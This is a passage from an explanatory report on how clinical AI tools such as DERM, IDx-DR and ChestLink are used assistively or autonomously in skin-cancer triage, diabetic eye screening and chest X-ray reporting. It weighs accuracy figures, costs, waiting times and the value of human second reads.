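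The second read met most of the five conditions for a real review. Qualified dermatologists saw the images and could overturn DERM's label before the patient was discharged. At two hospital trusts they overturned 40% to 50% of the discharges that DERM proposed, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), an assessment by NICE, which evaluates treatments and tests for the NHS. The weak point was the order of reading, because the dermatologists could see DERM's label. But they can hardly have been deferring to it when they overturned it so often. Perhaps their personal liability made them cautious.

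### What the second read caught

*Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions that DERM assessed at a hospital department in North West England. Every discharge that DERM proposed went to a human reviewer. The reviewers looked at 311 cases in which DERM had given a diagnosis, discharged 231 and sent 80 to see a dermatologist in person. Of those 80, 35 had biopsies and four (one in 20) had cancers that DERM had labelled benign. Three were basal cell carcinomas, which grow slowly and rarely spread, and one was a squamous cell carcinoma, which is more dangerous. Nobody biopsied the 231 discharged patients, so the study can't show how many cancers both DERM and the reviewers missed.

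Earnshaw and colleagues also report a sensitivity of 95.3% for DERM, compared with 88.5% for dermatologists. They calculated DERM's figure from biopsied lesions that had mostly gone straight from DERM to a clinic appointment, and acknowledge that it doesn't fully describe how DERM would perform alone.

NICE's assessors estimated that if DERM alone detects 95% of skin cancers, a second read raises the figure to about 98%. About 6% of urgent referrals turn out to be cancer. At that rate, 10,000 lesions that DERM can assess would include 600 cancers. DERM alone would miss 30 of them, and a second read would find 18 of those 30.

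A second read by the company's dermatologist costs £17, and each overturned discharge takes up a hospital dermatologist's time. Skin Analytics' *Deploying DERM in NHS Secondary Care* estimates that a hospital with 10,000 urgent referrals would save about £60,000 and 900 dermatologist appointments without the second read. About a quarter of lesions aren't eligible for DERM, for instance because hair covers them, so 10,000 referrals would contain fewer than 18 of these extra cancers. By these figures, finding each one costs roughly £3,000 to £4,500 and takes 50 to 70 appointments. This is a rough estimate from different datasets, one of them the seller's.

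The company's most prominently quoted figure is harder to interpret. The company says that DERM is 99.8% accurate in "ruling out cancer", compared with 98.9% for dermatologists. In the Edge Health report, the same two numbers apply only to melanoma. They are negative predictive values, the share of lesions labelled "not melanoma" that really aren't melanoma. Only 2.5% of the 33,693 lesions in DERM's data were melanomas, so a program that labelled every lesion "not melanoma" would have scored 97.5%. The dermatologists' figure comes from two studies with a total of 1,714 lesions.

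DERM labelled 59 of the 835 melanomas as something else. It gave 19 of these another suspicious label, which would still send the patient to a dermatologist. It gave the other 40, nearly 5% of all the melanomas, a benign label. A dermatologist doing a second read would have had a chance to find those 40. Dermatologists working without DERM also miss some melanomas, and NICE concluded that there was no evidence that DERM is less sensitive than dermatologists who assess patients remotely or in person.

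NICE recommended DERM in May 2025 for three years while Skin Analytics collects more evidence. It accepted autonomous use but asked that a clinician review cases from people with black or brown skin, for whom there is little data. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* adds that a hospital new to DERM should consider starting with a second read and can drop it "once there is local confidence". Skin Analytics' platform can automatically send patients with dark skin to a clinician if DERM would otherwise discharge them, which affects 2% to 4% of patients. A hospital that follows NICE's advice uses the same code assistively when clearing some patients and autonomously when clearing others.

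### Whether a clinician should see every case

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard and Eric Topol of Scripps Research think that radiologists and AI should do separate work, and that the usual assistive arrangement is a mistake. Their 2025 editorial in *Radiology* argues that radiologists who read alongside AI sometimes defer to it when it is wrong and sometimes ignore it when it is right. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes their three models. In the AI-first model, the software does early work such as collecting the patient's history from the records, and the radiologist then interprets the image. In the doctor-first model, the radiologist interprets the image and the software writes the report. In the case allocation model, the software handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two share the rest.

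Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that case allocation is the most promising of these. It also makes part of the work autonomous more clearly than the others do, and hospitals that use DERM without a second read have in effect adopted it.

The experiments support only part of this proposal. Radiologists at Nottingham found many more of the program's missed cancers when they read unaided, which is a good reason to withhold the output while they read, but not to remove the radiologists. Even when shown output that failed to flag these cancers, they found 39% of them, and with no reader none would have been found. The argument for letting software clear cases alone has to be that the software misses very few cancers and that clinicians' time does more good elsewhere. Rajpurkar and Topol recognise that this needs testing and call for pilot programmes that measure accuracy and patients' later outcomes.

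Those who want a clinician in every case draw the opposite lesson from automation bias. *Beyond autonomy*, an article that calls for AI "teammates" in place of AI doctors, treats it as proof that AI can undermine good clinicians. But if clinicians are so easily swayed, they are also a poor safeguard, at least when they can see the AI's answer as they read. Their argument works only if hospitals protect the clinician's independent judgement, for example by having the clinician read the case before seeing the AI's answer, and pay for the time that takes.

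A stronger reply is that clinicians do more than label images. Rishi Seth of the software company Rad AI makes this point about radiologists in AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, and DERM illustrates it. NICE's clinical experts noted that DERM recognises only six types of benign lesion, so a patient may learn that a lesion isn't cancer without learning what it is, and then wait for a routine appointment. A dermatologist who sees the patient in person could also examine the rest of the skin, though the experts conceded that the capacity for this doesn't currently exist. The patient representatives on NICE's committee preferred a face-to-face assessment and worried about AI working without review.

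Earnshaw and colleagues conclude from the four cancers they report that removing human review may be premature. That is a reasonable view of the patients whom DERM would discharge, but other patients are waiting for the same dermatologists. In 2023/24, 120,000 people on the urgent pathway did not have cancer diagnosed or ruled out within the 28-day standard. According to Edge Health, 23% of melanoma diagnoses in 2018 came from routine referrals, where the average wait has since grown to 17 weeks. If dropping the second read shortens that wait, it could bring forward some diagnoses while delaying others. It is still unclear whether it would, since many of the patients whom DERM discharges may join the routine queue. NICE has asked for data on this during the three-year trial period.

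## The recipient of the result: diabetic eye screening

A dermatologist who sees DERM's label can compare it with the photograph of the lesion. In diabetic eye screening, the software's result often goes to a family doctor who couldn't check it against the photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. High blood sugar can damage the retina. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, causes no symptoms at first but can destroy sight if nobody finds and treats it early. People with diabetes therefore need regular checks, in which an operator photographs both retinas and a person or a program looks for bleeding, leaking vessels and other signs of disease.

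Suppose a program labels a patient's photographs negative. Who receives that result determines what can happen to it:

- An eye specialist can look at the photographs, or at the eye itself, and overrule the program.
- A trained grader, who usually isn't a doctor, can look at the photographs and change the grade. According to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, the English programme expects its graders to find more than 85% of the cases that need referral, so they count as qualified reviewers for this task.
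- A primary care clinician, such as a family doctor, can refer the patient or arrange the next test, but usually can't tell whether the program is right.
- The patient can turn up for the next appointment or stay away.

Patients and most primary care clinicians can act on the result, but they cannot review it because they cannot interpret the photographs. A clinic that sends the result only to a family doctor has therefore made its use of the AI autonomous, even if it has never discussed whether anyone should review the results.

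### One photograph, three billing codes

When a US family practice photographs a patient's retinas, the billing code depends on who or what reads the images. Under code 92227, clinical staff at another site review them and write the report. Under 92228, a physician or other qualified professional at another site interprets them, in the wording reproduced by Palmetto (2024), a contractor for the public insurer Medicare. Under 92229, software at the practice analyses the images and produces the report.

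The codes used to depend partly on why the photograph was taken. According to Eyefinity's *CPT Code Description Modifications Effective January 1, 2021*, 92227 was for detecting retinal disease and 92228 for monitoring and managing active disease. Both now cover "detection or monitoring", so the wording separates them only by who reads the image. The older division survives in practice, since AAPC's *Ophthalmology and Optometry Coding Alert* still describes 92227 as mainly for early detection and says that a physician typically takes over once retinopathy is found.

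Under all three codes, the family doctor receives a report and can't check it against the photograph. Under the first two, however, a qualified person has looked at the photograph before the report arrives. Autonomy therefore depends on who receives the software's output, who may not be the person who receives the final report. If the practice's software sent its output to a remote ophthalmologist who read the images and wrote the report, the use would be assistive, even if the family doctor received the same text.

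Code 92229 originally described the software's analysis as "automated". The AMA's coding panel chose this word because the code set had no precedent for "autonomous", according to *Developing current procedural terminology codes that describe the work performed by machines* (Frank, Jarrin and colleagues, 2022). The panel changed the word in February 2022, the month after the AMA's taxonomy of assistive, augmentative and autonomous services took effect.

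Frank and colleagues objected that "automated" suggests only a gain in efficiency. For example, a hospital's system might calculate 3D volumes for every chest CT, although they are useful only for some patients. Nobody has judged that a particular patient needs the calculation, and there may be no separate service to pay for. A retinal program, by contrast, interprets one patient's images and reaches a clinical conclusion, which they regard as a distinct piece of medical work. Their argument is largely about payment, in which they had an interest. One of them, Michael Abràmoff, led the trial of IDx-DR, the first program of this kind, and the group's affiliations include its manufacturer.

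"Autonomous" is nevertheless the better word by the definitions used here, because the practice acts before anyone qualified has seen the photograph. The new wording hasn't made billing straightforward. CPT Assistant's *Coding Clarification* (2026), which the AMA published in May, refers to "ongoing questions" about how to report the three codes.

### The IDx-DR trial

The FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, in April 2018. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the first autonomous AI diagnostic system the agency authorised in any field of medicine. Laboratories had been reporting some Pap slides as normal on AutoPap's output alone since the late 1990s, so the claim depends on what counts as AI.

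The trial, which the manufacturer funded, tested a workflow as well as an algorithm. Ten primary care practices enrolled 900 adults who had diabetes but no known retinopathy. The operators were existing staff who had never photographed an eye before and received four hours of training. They took two photographs of each eye, and the software checked within seconds whether the quality was good enough. After three failed attempts, the operator used eye drops to widen the patient's pupils and could then try three more times.

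Certified photographers then took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same patients, along with scans that show swelling in the retina. Three expert readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's results. Both the experts' grades and the software's results were available for 819 patients, of whom 198 had "more than mild" retinopathy, the level at which US guidelines recommend an evaluation for treatment. IDx-DR detected 173 of them and wrongly flagged 65 of the other 621 patients. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity was 87.2% and its specificity 90.7%. It detected all 16 patients with proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage.

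An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the drop to the stricter reference standard, the inexperienced photographers and a less selected group of patients. How much each contributed can't be determined from the trial, so the whole ten-point drop shouldn't be attributed to conditions in the practices. A human examination might not have done better. In three earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite, ophthalmologists using an ophthalmoscope had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading standard, although with different patients.

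### What the practice does with each output

If the images are good enough, IDx-DR gives the practice one of two results. A positive result comes with the instruction to "refer to an eye care professional", and a negative one with the instruction to "rescreen in 12 months", as quoted in Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*. The FDA's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, adds instructions for patients who get no result.

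| Output | What the practice should do | When an eye specialist first examines the patient |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy detected | Refer the patient immediately | After the referral |
| Negative for more than mild retinopathy | Encourage the patient to test again, normally in 12 months | Perhaps never, if later tests are also negative |
| Insufficient quality | Retest immediately or refer, and refer if eye drops have already failed | After the referral |

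No qualified person examines the images before any of these steps, so the use is autonomous in every row, but the consequences of the software's mistakes differ. In the trial, 73% of positive results were correct, and a specialist would discover the false alarms after an unnecessary visit. Negative results were correct 96% of the time, but nobody would have checked the 25 that were wrong.

The FDA accepted this risk for two reasons. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so the next test gives another chance to find it, and patients should see an eye care professional anyway for conditions that IDx-DR doesn't detect. The second reason is weak because, according to Abràmoff and colleagues, fewer than half of people with diabetes keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. The software was wanted in family practices because so many patients miss these examinations.

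The label also says that physicians should "review IDx-DR results" and advise patients about referral. This instruction covers the result, not the photographs, so a practice can follow it fully without any review in the sense used here.

A recipient who could read the photographs might also notice other diseases. IDx-DR gave negative results to 6 of the 11 trial patients with an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and to 13 of the 26 with changes that can indicate macular degeneration. An ophthalmologist reading the same images might have followed these up. Abràmoff and colleagues stress that they didn't design the trial to measure this, and the label warns against relying on the software for any other disease.

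### Photographs that the software cannot grade

In the trial, 33 patients (about 4%) had images of insufficient quality even after the full protocol. Ten of them had more than mild retinopathy, so the lack of a result was no reassurance. (The FDA's summary gives the figure as 10 of 38.)

How a practice handles these patients changes how well it detects disease, even with the same software. Including the ungradable group, 208 patients had more than mild retinopathy. A practice that referred everyone without a result would send 183 of the 208 (88%) to a specialist, while one that treated "no result" as "no disease" would send only 173 (83%). The label requires a referral when there is no result, but the practice has to arrange it.

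A failed photograph can also be a sign of a different problem. The researchers couldn't fully analyse 73 patients, because of failed photographs or for other reasons. Of these, 48% had a clouded lens or one that couldn't be graded, compared with 10% of the other patients. Many of the 73 probably had cataracts and needed to see an eye specialist anyway.

The failure rate depends heavily on the clinic. Almost a quarter of the trial patients needed eye drops before the software could give a result, so a practice that skipped the drops would have far more ungradable images. In a Thai deployment, the software rejected between 8% and 39% of images, with poor lighting among the problems, according to Retinal Physician's overview. Sending every failure to a specialist is manageable at 4% but might overwhelm the eye clinic at 39%. A programme with human graders can send them the rejected images instead,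 since a grader may be able to read an image that the software cannot.

### Singapore and Thailand

Singapore's national programme photographs patients in primary care clinics and originally had trained graders read all the images. *Artificial intelligence for teleophthalmology-based diabetic retinopathy screening in a national programme* (Xie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) modelled two alternatives using data from 39,006 patients screened in 2015. Human grading cost $77 per patient per year. Fully automated screening, with no human assessment, would have cost $66. Semi-automated screening, in which the software filters the images and people assess those it flags, would have cost $62.

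Adding human graders to the automated system made it cheaper because having them remove false alarms cost less than dealing with those alarms later. *Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* lists the model's sensitivity as 89.9% in all three arrangements, but its specificity as 81.8% for the software alone and 99.6% for the software followed by graders. Among 1,000 people without the disease, the software alone would have raised 182 false alarms, compared with 4 in the semi-automated arrangement. A program with fewer false alarms could reverse the result, and *Artificial intelligence for telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening*, a review, identifies the software's specificity as the most important influence on the cost difference.

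Xie and colleagues concluded that their results favoured deep learning as "an assistive tool". The software is assistive for the patients it flags, because a grader then checks their images. No grader looks at the images of patients it clears, in either the assistive or the fully automated arrangement, so both are autonomous for negative results. The graders save money by correcting false alarms but have no opportunity to find disease the software missed.

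In the Thai deployment, the software gave a result and a referral recommendation in real time, and regional retina specialists read every image as a safety mechanism. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. About 31.5% of patients were referred, some because of ungradable images or poor eyesight rather than detected retinopathy.

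For sight-threatening retinopathy, the software's sensitivity was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked its results as a safety mechanism. Specificity was almost identical. The check could still have been useful, because the specialists may have caught cases that the software missed, but these averages don't show how many. If the specialists had been able to cancel referrals, they might also have cancelled some correct ones. Where a patient acted on the recommendation before a specialist had read the images, the software was being used autonomously and the specialist was auditing that use.

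### Programmes in 2025 and 2026

Singapore adopted the semi-automated arrangement nationally, using software called SELENA+. ADA Meeting News' *Specialists explain how to maximize impact of AI-enabled diabetes-related retinopathy screening* reports that the screening programme covers 120,000 to 200,000 people a year across 23 clinics. Synapxe, the country's public health technology agency, says the software could reduce the workload by up to 50%. A reduction that large is possible only if graders leave many images unread.

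Scotland has used software to sort retinal images since 2011. In England, a human grader still reads every image, and a second grader reads the abnormal and ungradable ones plus a random 10% of those the first grader considers normal. The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026) describes a 2024 proposal to replace the first grader with software and keep the rest of the process. The table shows who reads the images after the software in each arrangement.

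| Arrangement | When the software finds no disease | When the software finds disease |
|---|---|---|
| US practice using LumineticsCore | Nobody | Nobody before the referral |
| Scotland | Nobody | Up to three graders |
| Singapore | Nobody | Trained graders |
| Proposal for England | A grader, for a random 10% | One grader, or two if the case needs arbitration |
| Thai study | A retina specialist | A retina specialist |

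Scotland and the English proposal also send ungradable images to a grader, whereas a US practice has to refer the patient.

The English proposal would leave 90% of the software's negative results unreviewed, but the number of patients affected depends on which program the NHS chooses. Retinal Physician's overview describes a comparison of eight programs on about 200,000 screening visits in north-east London. The most selective program flagged 23% of visits and the least selective 74%. Under the proposed rule, the software alone would therefore send away about 69% of all patients until their next screening if the NHS chose the first program, and about 23% if it chose the second.

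The UK National Screening Committee's evidence review found three programs that were about as sensitive as human graders for disease needing referral, but all three had lower specificity. The review suggests studying whether the extra false alarms would change how second graders behave. This seems sensible, because a grader who has just dismissed many false alarms in a row may look less carefully at the next image. In May 2026, the committee still didn't recommend automated grading, according to its *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026). It opened a consultation that ran until 3 August on the review's conclusion that the NHS could test the better programs in real services.

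The United States has no national screening programme, so individual practices decide whether to buy the software. Three products have FDA clearance: LumineticsCore, EyeArt and AEYE-DS. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, a review, repeats the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics with LumineticsCore and notes that the manufacturer accepts liability by contract. *Finding a Safe, Efficacious, and Ethical Path Through the Development Process*, by Abramoff, Tobey and Char, makes the developer's liability part of the definition of "autonomous AI". This liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't affect who examines the images.

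### Whether patients go to the specialist

A positive result helps only if the patient then sees someone who can treat the disease. Software can give the result while the patient is still in the clinic, and several studies have found that this raises attendance at follow-up appointments.

A trial in Rwanda, described in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, isolated the effect of timing on whether patients attended a referral appointment. The software had already found that all 275 participants needed referral. The researchers randomly assigned them to hear this immediately or to receive advice later, after human grading. In the immediate group, 51.5% went to the appointment, compared with 39.6% in the delayed group.

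A larger trial in Tanzania found a bigger difference. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend specialist follow-up. According to a Xinhua report in 焦作网, *AI辅助筛查有助于糖尿病患者及时接受眼科诊疗* (2026), the trial included 2,378 people at 24 hospitals. Of those who needed referral, 35.9% in the AI group saw an eye specialist within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% in the conventional screening group. Those who went waited an average of 10.9 days in the AI group and 36.9 days in the other.

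*Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (Rahmati, Smith and colleagues, 2025) pooled six studies with 20,108 patients and found that AI assessment raised the odds of follow-up by a factor of 1.89. This number is hard to interpret because the studies measured different outcomes. In a US trial of young people with diabetes, 16 of the 25 referred after AI screening (64%) went to a specialist. The comparison figure, 18 of 82 (22%), is the share of the control group who went for a first eye examination. The Johns Hopkins study, which supplied most of the patients, measured how many had their routine check, not how many followed up a positive result.

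The two randomised trials in Africa are better evidence, but they support fast results more than autonomy. The Tanzanian researchers think the difference between their groups may partly reflect how patients received their results. Staff could advise people in the AI group face to face, while those in the other group often got a phone call weeks later. Human graders can be faster than that. Before Singapore introduced its software, its central graders almost always reported within a day and often within an hour, according to *Two Singapore public healthcare AI applications for national screening programs*. A programme with graders that fast might get much of the same benefit while keeping a person in the workflow, although countries with few graders may not have that choice.

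Even with immediate results, nearly two-thirds of the people in the Tanzanian AI group who needed a specialist hadn't seen one after eight weeks. The researchers say that better screening has to come with better access to specialist care.

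## Triage and uncertain results: which cases reach a clinician

The eye screening programmes in Singapore and Scotland use software to select which photographs a grader reads. Hospitals that sort images in a similar way usually call it triage. The word covers several arrangements, which differ most in what happens to a patient whose disease the software misses.

### Alerting, reordering and removing

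A hospital can use a program that looks for blocked arteries on CT scans of the brain and alerts a stroke specialist when it finds one, while a radiologist reads all the scans in the usual order. The alert determines only whether the specialist looks early, and the specialist examines the scan before treating anyone. If the program misses a blockage, the patient gets the same reading at the same time as they would without the program, unless staff have begun to take the lack of an alert as a sign that no artery is blocked.

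The hospital can instead let the program reorder the queue so that the radiologist reads flagged scans first. The program's role in diagnosis remains assistive, because a radiologist still reads every scan, but its output determines who waits. If the program misses a blockage, the radiologist reads that patient's scan after all the flagged ones.

Under a third arrangement, the hospital removes the images that the program classifies as normal, and no one reads them. Few hospitals would want this for suspected strokes, but several companies and research groups propose it for chest X-rays. It is attractive because it leaves radiologists with fewer images to read, as *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists’ workload* points out.

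| Arrangement | What the software's output settles | What a missed disease costs the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Alerting a specialist | Who looks early | The benefit of the alert |
| Reordering the queue | When a radiologist reads the image | A longer wait than without software |
| Removing images from reading | Whether anyone reads the image | The diagnosis, until new symptoms or another test reveal the disease |

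The American CADt class excludes removal. Some breast screening programmes also let software choose the number of readers.

### Why unflagged patients wait longer

Reordering scans on its own redistributes waiting time without reducing the total. Suppose ten scans are waiting, each takes three minutes to read, and the software moves the last one to the front. That patient waits 27 minutes less, and the other nine each wait three minutes more, for a total of 27 minutes.

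How much the unflagged patients lose depends on how busy the radiologist is and how many scans the software flags. Queueing theory can estimate this by treating radiologists as servers and images as customers, the approach of *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023). Let *S* be the average reading time, *ρ* the share of the radiologist's time that reading takes up, and *ρ₊* the part of *ρ* that goes to flagged scans. Assume that scans arrive at random, that reading times follow an exponential distribution, and that a single radiologist finishes each scan before opening the next. The average waits are then:

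- without software: *ρS* / (1 − *ρ*)
- with software, for flagged scans: *ρS* / (1 − *ρ₊*)
- with software, for unflagged scans: *ρS* / ((1 − *ρ*)(1 − *ρ₊*))

If a radiologist takes 30 minutes to read a scan and is busy 80% of the time, patients wait an average of 120 minutes without software. If software flags a fifth of the scans for priority reading, flagged patients wait an average of 29 minutes and the others wait 143. Lowering the threshold so that the software flags half of the scans raises these waits to 40 and 200 minutes. Patients whose disease the software missed are all in the slower group, and they wait longer when the threshold produces more false alarms.

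Patients with diseases that the software doesn't look for are mostly in the slower group too. In *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025), Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues at the FDA simulated a queue of brain scans from patients with a blocked artery or one of two kinds of bleeding around the brain, subdural or subarachnoid haemorrhage. One program looked for blocked arteries and another for subdural haemorrhage. Patients with either condition waited less than they would have without software. Patients with subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is also an emergency, waited considerably longer because no program looked for it. A few of them moved forward because the bleeding program wrongly flagged their scans as subdural haemorrhage.

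A hospital that measured only the conditions its software targets would see only benefits here. Mastrianni and colleagues argue that assessments of such a device should also count patients outside its target group. They have not yet confirmed their predictions for several programs running at once with hospital data, although an earlier model for a single program matched real waiting times.

Patients whose X-rays are not flagged need not wait longer if the radiologist also gets faster. In *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists at Changi General Hospital in Singapore reported 1,054 chest X-rays in order of arrival. After a four-week break, they reported the same X-rays in an order set by software, which also suggested findings for the report. The average time from the start of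 a session to the finished report fell from 711 to 42 minutes for critical X-rays, and from 826 to 88 minutes for normal ones. Reordering could not have sped up both groups, so most of the gain for the normal X-rays must have come from the reporting tool, which cut the median time spent on each one from 2 minutes to 12 seconds.

Twelve seconds may be enough for an experienced radiologist to confirm that an X-ray is normal, or it may mean that the review is becoming a formality. The radiologists removed at least one of the software's findings in 47% of all cases but added a finding that it had not flagged in only 3%, perhaps because there was little to add. Sridharan and colleagues measured speed, not accuracy, so their results don't show whether the radiologists reviewed the X-rays carefully enough.

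### Faster reports without faster diagnoses

Moving a patient forward in the reading queue helps only if the next step can also happen sooner. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) found that the time hospitals saved with triage software varied with the radiologists' workflow, and a large English trial found that this saving can disappear later in the patient's care.

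*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 93,326 chest X-rays requested from primary care. The software, qXR, checked every X-ray and marked possible abnormalities. On randomly chosen days, it also notified the reporting staff of suspicious X-rays so that they could read these first. The median time from X-ray to report was 34 hours with this prioritization and 47 hours without it. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days in both groups. The time to a diagnosis of lung cancer was 44 days with prioritization and 46 without, a difference that was not statistically significant.

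Woznitza and colleagues think the reports didn't arrive early enough to change what happened next, partly because the hospitals had little capacity to arrange scans at short notice. Patients had same-day CT scans, which the national guidelines recommend, 88 times with reordering and 84 times without. In an earlier trial by members of the same team, radiographers reported X-rays immediately, without any software, and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT scan the same day. That cut the time to diagnosis from 63 days to 32.

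The English trial also gives some idea of how much removal might delay diagnosis. Doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 patients, and qXR had classified the X-rays of 55 of them as normal. The reporting staff had called 22 of those 55 X-rays abnormal, and these patients were diagnosed after a median of 50 days. For the other 33, where the staff also saw nothing abnormal, the median was 177 days. If the hospitals had stopped reading the X-rays that qXR classified as normal, the 22 patients might have waited about as long as the 33.

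This comparison is rough because the hospitals used qXR to support decisions, not to clear X-rays on its own, and a program meant for clearing would use a more cautious threshold. The staff also missed cases. They reported a normal X-ray in 53 patients with cancer where qXR had found something, and those patients waited a median of 106 days.

### Deferral and the arithmetic of clearing X-rays

A program that clears some X-rays without a radiologist reading them has to refer uncertain cases to a person. In principle, it could use two thresholds, clearing images that score below the lower one, labelling those above the upper one abnormal and referring those in between. For chest X-rays, a single cautious threshold is usually enough. The program clears only the X-rays it rates as very likely to be normal, and a radiologist reads all the others, whether their scores suggest an abnormality or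 are inconclusive.

Three numbers determine how this works out: the program's sensitivity *Se*, its specificity *Sp* and the share *p* of X-rays that are abnormal. The share of all X-rays that the program clears is

(1 − *Se*)*p* + *Sp*(1 − *p*).

The first term counts the abnormal X-rays that the program wrongly clears, and the second counts the normal ones that it correctly clears. The fraction of cleared X-rays that are abnormal is therefore (1 − *Se*)*p* divided by the whole expression.

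In these formulas, sensitivity is the share of abnormal X-rays that the program passes to a radiologist, even if it can't identify the abnormality. A program that cleared no X-rays would have a sensitivity of 100% and be useless. High sensitivity is therefore hard to interpret without the specificity, which determines how much work the program saves.

*Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026), a review of the prospects for this kind of reporting in Britain, found specificities between 28% and 67% in studies where sensitivity exceeded 99%. The table applies both ends of that range to 10,000 X-rays, assuming a sensitivity of 99%.

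| Abnormal X-rays | Specificity | X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays among them | Abnormal fraction | X-rays left to read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 67% | 4,060 | 40 | 1.0% | 5,940 |
| 40% | 28% | 1,720 | 40 | 2.3% | 8,280 |
| 10% | 67% | 6,040 | 10 | 0.2% | 3,960 |
| 10% | 28% | 2,530 | 10 | 0.4% | 7,470 |

At a given prevalence, the program with the lower specificity misses the same number of abnormal X-rays as the other one. Abnormal X-rays make up a larger fraction of those it clears only because it clears fewer normal ones. A hospital that compared the two programs by this fraction alone might wrongly conclude that the lower-specificity program endangers more patients. The actual difference is that it saves less than half as much work.

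Prevalence matters at least as much. The rows with 10% prevalence are closer to preventive screening, for which *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives a range of 1% to 20%.

Clearing X-rays also leaves radiologists with a higher proportion of abnormal ones. In the first row, 40% of all the X-rays are abnormal, but 67% of those left to read are. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who seldom see a normal X-ray will become less confident in recognising one, and that trainees will not learn to. They suggest putting a random selection of the cleared X-rays back into the queue. The hospital would then also find out how often the software wrongly clears an X-ray, which it would otherwise learn only when a patient came to harm.

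### ChestLink and the Danish studies

The best-known product for clearing chest X-rays is ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit. It writes final reports for X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists. According to Nash and colleagues, it received the first European CE mark for autonomous reporting of chest X-rays, though British law still requires a person to sign each report. The imaging company Sectra has since acquired Oxipit and promotes its software as a way to clear normal exams from the worklist, as SIIM's *AI in Practice* describes.

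In an early independent test, published in 2023 as *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, Plesner, Müller and colleagues ran a program on the X-rays of 1,529 patients from four hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* identifies the program as ChestLink version 2.6. Three thoracic radiologists had classed 1,100 of the X-rays as abnormal and 429 as normal. ChestLink would have cleared 120 of the normal ones and 10 of the abnormal ones, including one of the 617 with a critical finding.

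Its sensitivity was therefore 99.1%, but 10 of the 130 X-rays it cleared (7.7%) were abnormal. Both figures can be true because 72% of these patients had an abnormal X-ray and the program recognised only 28% of the normal ones. The 120 normal X-rays it cleared were 7.8% of the total. Among outpatients, who are generally healthier, the rate was 11.6%, according to RSNA. Erik Ranschaert, a visiting professor at Ghent University, writes on Oxipit's website that autonomous software can safely filter out 20% to 40% of chest X-rays in a general hospital, which is much more than it would have filtered out in the Danish hospitals.

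Plesner and colleagues also compared the program with the reports radiologists had written at the time. Those reports mentioned an abnormality in 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones, while ChestLink withheld a normal report for 99.1% and 99.8%. These percentages are not directly comparable, because a radiologist has to decide what is wrong and whether it is worth reporting, and the program only had to withhold a normal report. It also withheld one from 309 of the 429 patients whose X-rays were normal.

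A second Danish study, *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), looked for a suitable threshold. It used another company's program on 1,961 X-rays, of which 730 had nothing that needed attention. The table gives the results at three settings, with X-ray counts calculated from the published percentages.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | X-rays correctly cleared | X-rays wrongly cleared |
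|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 24.5% | 179 | 1 |
| 99.0% | 47.1% | 344 | 12 |
| 98.0% | 52.7% | 385 | 25 |

Moving from the strictest setting to the middle one clears 165 more harmless X-rays but adds 11 misses. The next step clears only 41 more and adds about 12 misses. A hospital might accept the first change but not the second, though the right choice also depends on how serious the misses are.

On average, the program's misses were more serious than the radiologists'. When the researchers set its threshold so that it missed as many X-rays as the original reports did, it missed critical findings in 2.2% of the X-rays that needed attention, compared with 1.1% for the reports. Louis Plesner, who led the study, said in RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays* that radiologists probably did better because they consider the patient's condition when they interpret an X-ray.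 An autonomous program therefore has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to be equally safe. In this study, the program's rate of critical misses was no higher than the reports' once its sensitivity reached about 95%.

### One model in two products?

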